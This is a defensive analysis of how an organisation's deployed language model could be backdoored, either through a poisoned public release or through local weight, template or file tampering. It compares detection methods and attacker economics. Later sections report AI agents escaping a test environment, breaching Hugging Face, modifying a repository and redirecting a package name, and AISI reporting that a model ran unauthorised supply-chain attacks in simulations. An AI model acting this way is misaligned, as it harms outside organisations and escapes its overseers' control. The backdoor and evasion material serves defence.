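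The ministry would have to recalibrate the monitor after each change to its model or serving software. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues found different error patterns in every combination they tested and advise calibrating each deployment separately. Their procedure used 250 honest answers per model, so it takes little computing, but the ministry must be confident that nobody has tampered with those answers.

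### Checking an answer without running the model again

Replay needs a second server powerful enough to run the model. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) presents a check for customers of a remote server who lack such hardware. As the server answers a question, it produces a commitment, a short mathematical tag that binds it to the results of its intermediate calculations. The customer then asks for proofs about selected parts of the model. If the server changed those results after committing to them, the proofs fail.

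With LLaMA2, TensorCommitments added 0.97% to the server's time, and checking took 0.12% of the time needed to run the model. According to Rinberg and colleagues, older methods based on zero-knowledge proofs, which can prove a calculation correct without revealing the model, need hundreds to thousands of seconds per token at this scale. The low overhead makes TensorCommitments more practical for a ministry that pays for a hosted service than for one that already owns suitable servers.

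The customer checks only selected layers, so the chance of missing a wrong answer depends on which layers it chooses. The method also needs a trusted party to publish the correct model and the mathematical setup beforehand. Baser and colleagues state that their checks do not establish provenance. If the ministry registers an altered tuned model as the correct one, the proofs will show only that the server ran that model.

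### Testing what the model does

When the ministry has no clean reference, it can still test the model by keeping a list of questions with known answers and asking them again after each change. This catches sabotage and careless edits that damage the model's performance on ordinary tasks. Writing good questions takes staff time and running them takes computing time, but the test requires no access to the weights.

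A rare trigger is much harder to find. If the trigger is an unknown pair of words from a vocabulary of 20,000, there are 400 million possible pairs. Testing them all at one per second would take almost 13 years, and the ministry would still have to recognise the bad answer when it appeared. Microsoft and NVIDIA write that "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves."

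Banerjee is less worried about very narrow triggers because they affect few users, while broad ones are more likely to be caught in testing. That reasoning applies to an attacker who wants to damage a whole economy. An attacker targeting the ministry loses little by using a narrow trigger, since only the ministry's own cases matter.

He also suggests a more focused test for poisoned training data. A developer with a tamper-proof record of its training data can run all the data through the finished model and watch for bad behaviour. The inputs would then include any trigger that came from the data. This would take a lot of computation for a developer with trillions of words, but the ministry could do it with its few thousand fine-tuning documents. The test would miss triggers that an intruder added by editing the weights directly or that came with the public release.

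Behavioural tests can reveal any type of tampering, but only if a test happens to activate the change. The table shows which types the other checks can reveal or prevent.

| When the flaw enters | Hash or signature | Attestation at loading | Memory protection | Replay with a clean approved copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the ministry downloads the release | No | No | No | No |
| During fine-tuning, before the ministry signs the result | No | No | No | No |
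| In the stored weights, after signing | Yes, at the next check | Yes, at the next load, if it covers the model files | No | Yes, if the sample includes an affected request |
| In the template or tokenizer, after signing | Yes, if the signed list includes the file | Yes, if it covers the file | No | Yes, if it compares the user's original message and the final text |
| In memory, after loading | No | No | Blocks many changes from outside the serving program | Yes, if the sample includes an affected request |

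Because a narrow backdoor can pass every check, Microsoft and NVIDIA also recommend controls that limit its effects, such as filtering outputs, restricting access and keeping people involved in decisions. At the ministry, an official who looks up the pension rule before refusing a claim may catch a false answer without learning that someone altered the model.

### Are direct weight changes a low priority?

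In a study of AI integrity for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, Banerjee and Aarne rank poisoned training data as the main threat. They give direct changes to weights a lower priority because they consider such changes relatively easy to detect. If that holds for the ministry, tampering with its own deployment is less attractive to an attacker than it looks.

An attacker who sets many weights to zero, for example, leaves zeros that anyone inspecting the model can see. Adding random noise makes the model worse at predicting text, which causes a sudden rise in its loss, a measure of prediction error. Developers save copies of a model throughout training and record the loss for each, so a jump would stand out against the expected curve.

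Both examples are crude sabotage. Some careless backdoors would fail the same test, including Tanveer's edit to Phi-4-mini, which badly damaged its ability to predict text. But a small targeted edit can leave the average loss almost unchanged. If a model's average loss on 100,000 test passages is 2.0, and an edit adds 10 to the loss on the one passage that contains the trigger, the average rises to 2.0001.

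The developer could still find the edit by comparing hashes or weights with a saved copy. Tanveer's smallest successful edit stood out in such a comparison. So Banerjee and Aarne's conclusion can hold for small edits, but the evidence has to come from an exact comparison instead of a loss curve.

It also assumes that somebody has the records and uses them. Banerjee concedes in his essay that developers may be moving too fast to run these checks. An organisation that downloads an open-weight model usually receives only the finished weights, without the saved copies and loss records from training. The ministry can keep such records for its own fine-tuning, but a contractor who runs the job may delete them afterwards.

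Banerjee and Aarne study only the most advanced models and the companies that build them, so they do not claim that every user of a smaller model could detect a change this easily. Their ranking is reasonable for a developer with complete records, but direct changes deserve a much higher priority for a deployer without a protected reference copy.

In a model swap, an attacker trains a poisoned model elsewhere and puts it in place of the legitimate one. This bypasses every protection on the training data, and the replacement need not contain obvious signs of tampering such as zeros or noise. The recommended defense is to sign each saved version and check its hash at every stage of development.

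For the ministry, an edit and a swap differ little, because an intruder can edit a copy of the tuned model elsewhere and save it over the original. Either way, one file changes, and the same hash comparison detects it. The exception therefore covers the kind of local tampering that should concern the ministry most.

### A data centre designed to prevent tampering

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes a more ambitious design for models that governments might use in national security. It describes data centers built only to run trained models and protect them from the most advanced state attackers. RAND rates the design at Security Level 5, the highest of its five levels.

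The design divides the system into strictly separated parts, so that breaking into one does not give an intruder access to the rest. Data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction, control some of the connections between parts. Engineers would also leave out every feature the facility does not need and use formal methods to prove mathematically that the most critical components follow their specifications.

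These measures would make most forms of local tampering much harder. An intruder could not easily move from an office computer to the inference server, and would have less software to search for flaws. RAND says organisations could build such facilities today with proven technology. But it recommends detailed design work and prototypes as the next step, so its claim is based on engineering analysis rather than results from a working facility.

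The protection requires limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND accepts that these constraints make the design unsuitable for general use and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The ministry, with 2,000 staff in ordinary offices and a model that needs updating whenever pension law changes, would find all three constraints hard to work under.

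The ministry would still have to bring a model into the facility. If the developer had poisoned the release, or a contractor had altered the model during fine-tuning, the facility would protect the backdoor from interference along with the rest of the model.

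## Under which conditions does each route serve an attacker better?

A security team can compare the two routes by estimating the chance of each step an attacker has to complete and multiplying the results. A poisoned public release works against the ministry with probability *a* × *s* × *t*:

- *a* is the chance that the ministry adopts the poisoned release.
- *s* is the chance that the backdoor then survives the ministry's fine-tuning and compression.
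- *t* is the chance that the trigger then occurs and has its effect before anyone notices.

Local tampering works with probability *p* × *w* × *k*:

- *p* is the chance that the attacker gains write access to something that determines the model's answers.
- *w* is the chance that the change then does what the attacker wants without obvious damage.
- *k* is the chance that the change then lasts until the attacker needs it.

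With invented numbers, the comparison might look like this:

```
Public release:    a × s × t = 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.03
Local tampering:   p × w × k = 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.08
```

Local tampering succeeds 8% of the time and the poisoned release 3%. On these numbers, local tampering is the better choice for an attacker whose chance of getting write access, *p*, is above 0.075. The ministry can make the poisoned release the better choice, without making a break-in any harder, by checking its model often enough to push *k* below about 0.19.

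### Adding the costs

An attacker's expected gain is the chance of success times the value of success, minus the cost of the attempt, minus the chance of being traced times the resulting loss. The figures below are also invented and use arbitrary units. Success is worth 100, and being traced means a loss of 20.

| | Public release | Local tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success × value | 0.03 × 100 = 3 | 0.08 × 100 = 8 |
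| Cost of the attempt | 1 | 4 |
| Chance of being traced × loss | 0.05 × 20 = 1 | 0.10 × 20 = 2 |
| Expected gain | 1 | 2 |

Local tampering still comes out ahead, but if the break-in cost 5 units instead of 4, the two would be equal.

States also have reasons to avoid breaking into a victim's deployment. Banerjee and Aarne note that a government caught attacking American companies risks diplomatic damage and retaliation. Even a rich state has a limited supply of zero-days, which are flaws unknown to a product's maker, and may not want to use one on a minor target. Poisoning a public release avoids most of this burden, since training a backdoor can cost under $50, but each time the backdoor activates by accident outside the target, the risk of exposure grows.

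### Which of the numbers have evidence behind them?

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) took a similar approach in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, building nine models of cyberattacks in which criminals or states use AI. Each model combines the number of attackers, how often they try, their chance of completing every step, and the damage they cause. For one of the models, nine security experts gave estimates, discussed their differences and then estimated again.

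The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities, so the costs in the table above are probably harder to estimate than the six chances. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers for now, but argue that publishing numbers lets experts see precisely where they disagree.

The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), uses a range of values for each input. Doing the same here shows how uncertain the 8% and 3% estimates are. If *a* is between 0.02 and 0.3, *s* between 0.3 and 0.9, and *t* between 0.2 and 0.8, the poisoned release has a 0.1% to 22% chance of success. If *p* is between 0.02 and 0.5, *w* between 0.5 and 0.9, and *k* between 0.2 and 0.9, local tampering has a 0.2% to 41% chance. Nearly all of the first range falls within the second, so the ministry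 has to narrow both with facts about its own systems.

| Input | What evidence exists | What nobody has measured |
|---|---|---|
| *a*: adoption | Download counts and public announcements | How likely one organisation is to adopt one release |
| *s*: survival | Backdoors that lasted through further clean training or safety training | Survival through a typical organisation's fine-tuning |
| *t*: trigger | Tests in which backdoors fired on nearly every triggered prompt | How often a narrow trigger occurs in a real victim's work |
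| *p*: write access | Simulated network attacks and real break-ins | Success rates against well-defended organisations |
| *w*: working change | Altered templates that made most answers wrong; weight edits that often failed | Believable false advice on one subject from a large model |
| *k*: persistence | Very little | How often organisations check or replace their models |

The ministry can learn more about *k* than any attacker can, because it knows how often it checks its hashes and when it plans to replace the model.

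### One victim within reach

For a contractor who can already save files to the ministry's model store, *p* is 1. If the other numbers stay the same, local tampering succeeds 40% of the time, compared with 3% for a poisoned release, and the contractor doesn't have to pay for a break-in. This comparison covers only the two ways of corrupting a model. Someone with wider access can often mislead staff more easily without tampering with the model.

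Frequent checks would sharply reduce the contractor's advantage. If they lowered *k* to 0.05, the contractor's chance of success would fall to 4%, barely above that of the poisoned release. The ministry would also discover most attempts, and only a few people would have had the access to make them.

### An isolated network that imports public models

Some defence and intelligence networks have no connection to the internet, so an outsider might have only a 1% chance of gaining write access. Local tampering would then have a 0.4% chance of success. The poisoned release would still have a 3% chance of success, because the organisation's own staff carry the file inside.

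On an isolated network, a backdoor can only give false answers or write flawed code, and the attacker may never learn whether it worked. But a rare trigger has more time to occur if the network rarely replaces its models.

Local tampering remains the better route for an attacker who works where files enter the network. That person could swap a model after staff have checked it, so the organisation should check the hash again on the isolated side.

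### Many victims, or unknown ones

Poisoning one release costs about the same whether it reaches three ministries or 100, while tampering locally requires a new break-in for each victim. Under the table's invented costs, each route has an expected gain of 4 units with two victims. With three victims, the expected gain is 7 units for the poisoned release and 6 for local tampering, and with 100 it is 298 and 200.

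The real lead would probably be smaller, because anyone who discovers the poisoned release can warn all 100 ministries, while a ministry that finds an altered file on its own server may have no way of knowing that the other 99 have the same problem.

Banerjee and Aarne illustrate the appeal of scale with a fictional attack set in 2028. After years of breaking into one codebase at a time, Chinese operatives poison a single coding agent that writes software for much of the American economy. The developer discovers the attack nine months later, and every system updated in that time becomes suspect. That suspicion adds to the damage, which helps an attacker who wants disruption.

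In the story, the operatives first break into the developer's network to learn how it filters training data. Poisoning a release can therefore also require an intrusion, and the developer may be much better defended than any of its customers. A realistic estimate for that version of the attack would multiply *a* × *s* × *t* by the chance of breaking into the developer's network.

An attacker who doesn't yet know which organisations will matter has no server to break into, so only a public release is any use.

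### A victim that uses a provider's hosted model

If the ministry sends its questions to a model that a provider runs, an attacker who wants to change the weights has to break into the provider. The altered model would probably serve many other customers, so the attacker would need a narrow trigger and would lose the main advantage of tampering locally.

A poisoned public release can still reach the ministry if the provider offers open-weight models. The provider may choose the version, and the ministry usually can't check the file. If the model is closed, an outsider who can't get into the provider has to plant documents and hope they end up in the model's training data, which Banerjee and Aarne describe as "spray and pray". Against this kind of victim, an outsider would usually do better by stealing the ministry's account or altering its application than by attempting either route.

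### An attacker who already controls the release

If the developer plants the backdoor itself, and the ministry already uses its models and normally installs each new version, *a* might be 0.9. The chance of success would then rise to 27%, more than three times that of an outsider who tampers locally.

A developer with other customers also loses more if the attack is traced to it, though a state that forces the developer to cooperate may care less about the developer's future.

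Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, accepts that Chinese models could contain backdoors but argues against judging models by country of origin alone. His example is Hugging Face's response to its July 2026 breach. The company first tried to analyse the attack with American commercial models, which refused much of the work because it involved real attack commands. It then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines.

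Nothing suggests that GLM-5.2 contained a backdoor, and the analysis succeeded. But an emergency can raise *a* overnight and leave the victim little time to examine what it installs. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advises others to have a capable model vetted and ready before an incident.

### Routes between the two

An attacker can aim a public release at fewer people or replace a file on its way to the victim. A narrower target generally requires more access.

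Poisoning a specialised derivative requires the least access, because the attacker needs only an ordinary account on a model hub. A model already tuned for one country's pension law, in that country's language, would interest the target ministry and hardly anyone else, so few outsiders would download and examine it. The difficulty is making the model good enough that the ministry prefers an unknown publisher's work to its own.

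An attacker who steals a publisher's account can replace a model that the ministry already trusts. The credentials for such an account are not always hard to find. In its August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI says that one of its agents found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset and confirmed that they gave write access to the platform. The report describes agents using exposed credentials to create datasets and repositories, but it does not describe them replacing anyone's model.

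A replaced model reaches everyone who downloads it, though the attacker can restore the original after a short time. One of the Diffusers flaws that Hugging Face has since fixed made the library miss custom code that a publisher added in a gap of about 0.3 seconds during a first download, according to Infosecurity Magazine. A brief change to a popular repository could therefore limit the victims to whoever was downloading it at that moment, but the attacker couldn't choose who they were.

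The most precise of these methods is to deliver an altered file to one downloader and the normal file to everyone else. The attacker must control the hub, a mirror of it, or the store from which the victim's machines download files. OpenAI reports that its agents did something similar to its own package store in July 2026, when they made the trusted name of a software image point to content they controlled. OpenAI found no evidence that any other machine fetched or ran the substitute.

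| Route | Access the attacker needs | Who receives the flaw | Check most likely to catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular public release | Control of the release, or an altered copy that people choose | Everyone who downloads it | Tests by outside researchers |
| Specialised derivative | A hub account and a useful model | The few organisations that want it | Vetting the publisher |
| Stolen publisher account | Credentials with write access | Everyone who downloads during the change | The publisher's signature, if the key is kept elsewhere |
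| File altered for one downloader | Control of the hub, a mirror or the victim's download store | One organisation | A hash from an independent source |
| Local tampering | Write access inside the victim | One deployment | The hash of the approved copy |

### Is AI making intrusion cheaper?

Breaking into a network takes skilled people many hours. If AI can do that work, each attempt needs less human labor and *p* may rise. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well AI can do it with The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human an estimated 20 hours.

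In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model was the first to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Ten attempts each are too few to show that the newer version is twice as likely to succeed.

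These rates cannot simply replace *p* in the formula, because the simulated attacker starts with access to the network, faces no active defenders and is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI says it cannot tell whether the model could attack a well-defended system.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the goal of the exercise as taking sensitive data from an internal database. No step alters a model's weights, so the results provide no evidence about *w* or *k*.

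At most, they are relevant to one part of *p*. Suppose an attacker has a 25% chance of getting into the ministry's network and then a 30% chance of reaching the model, so *p* is 0.075, the break-even point in the first example. If better AI doubled the second chance to 60%, *p* would be 0.15, and local tampering would be twice as likely to succeed as the poisoned release.

Two other studies cover some of what AISI's exercise leaves out. In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), leading AI systems completed a "non-trivial fraction" of realistic attack tasks, which included changing malicious files to get past a machine's defences. Murray and colleagues place getting into a network among the three stages of an attack where AI helps most, though they base this on estimates rather than observed attacks.

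The ability to run such attacks is also spreading. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) cites AISI's finding that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best models in cyber tests, down from 6 to 10 months in 2025. AISI cautions that open-weight models may not match the latest jumps as quickly. Uren expects that they will soon be capable of an attack like the one on Hugging Face. An attacker can remove an open-weight model's safeguards and run it without a provider watching.

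Defenders benefit too. In a two-week exercise, AISI used several leading models to search a test version of its own platform for weaknesses. They found a previously unknown fault that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. So whether *p* rises at the ministry depends partly on whether its staff use these tools before an attacker does.

AI may also help attackers poison public releases. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations. If AI makes both publishers and victims easier to compromise, the relative advantages of the two routes could stay the same.

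### What happened at Hugging Face

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face shows that AI agents can break into a real company's systems. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, with some safeguards off. The agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in a software service to get out of their test environment and onto the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face using exposed credentials and flaws in its systems. According to OpenAI, they took under 13 hours to go from running code on one machine to having administrator-level access in several groups of machines.

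*More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, or roughly 160 an hour. About 700 agents took part, according to *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (Washington Examiner, 2026). Most of the actions failed, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, but together they gave the agents a way in. A human team could not sustain so many failed attempts.

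So much activity is also easier to notice. Hugging Face caught the intrusion with software that looks for unusual patterns in its security records. But an alarm helps only if someone acts on it. OpenAI's monitoring had flagged related activity on 27 June, and its on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop.

The agents were looking for answers to the test OpenAI had set them, so altering a model would not have helped. According to the summary Schneier quotes, the only customer content they opened was five datasets that appeared connected with such tests. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models.

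Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the absence of an unauthorised package does not prove the agents lacked write access. OpenAI confirms that the agents modified a private code repository and proposed merging the change, though nobody merged or released it.

The breach is therefore evidence about *p*, but not about whether an intruder could make a model mislead its users or keep the change in place for months. For the ministry, *p* may also be lower than the breach suggests. Hugging Face's business requires it to process files from strangers, and the agents got in through the system that does this. A ministry that accepts files only from its own staff has no such system to exploit.

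### Poisoning or infrastructure?

Specialists disagree about which problem deserves more attention. Banerjee and Aarne rank poisoned training data as the main threat. They are concerned with leading models that much of a government or an economy relies on, where even a small chance of success can be very valuable to an attacker.

Security practitioners who commented on the Hugging Face breach emphasise infrastructure. Jeremy Powell of Sumo Logic told Infosecurity Magazine that the defences that matter now are "the unglamorous ones". He listed limits on outgoing connections, separation between parts of a network, careful handling of credentials, and fast detection. His company sells log-management software, but the breach supports him at least on credentials, since the agents relied on exposed ones throughout.

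The two views concern different victims, so they conflict less than they seem to. Banerjee and Aarne include infrastructure security among their four recommended approaches, and some of the poisoning they fear requires an insider at the developer. The practitioners' measures lower *p* for the ministry, which keeps its own tuned copy. They do little to stop a poisoned release from giving false pension advice, although limits on outgoing connections would also prevent a backdoored model from sending documents to an outside address.
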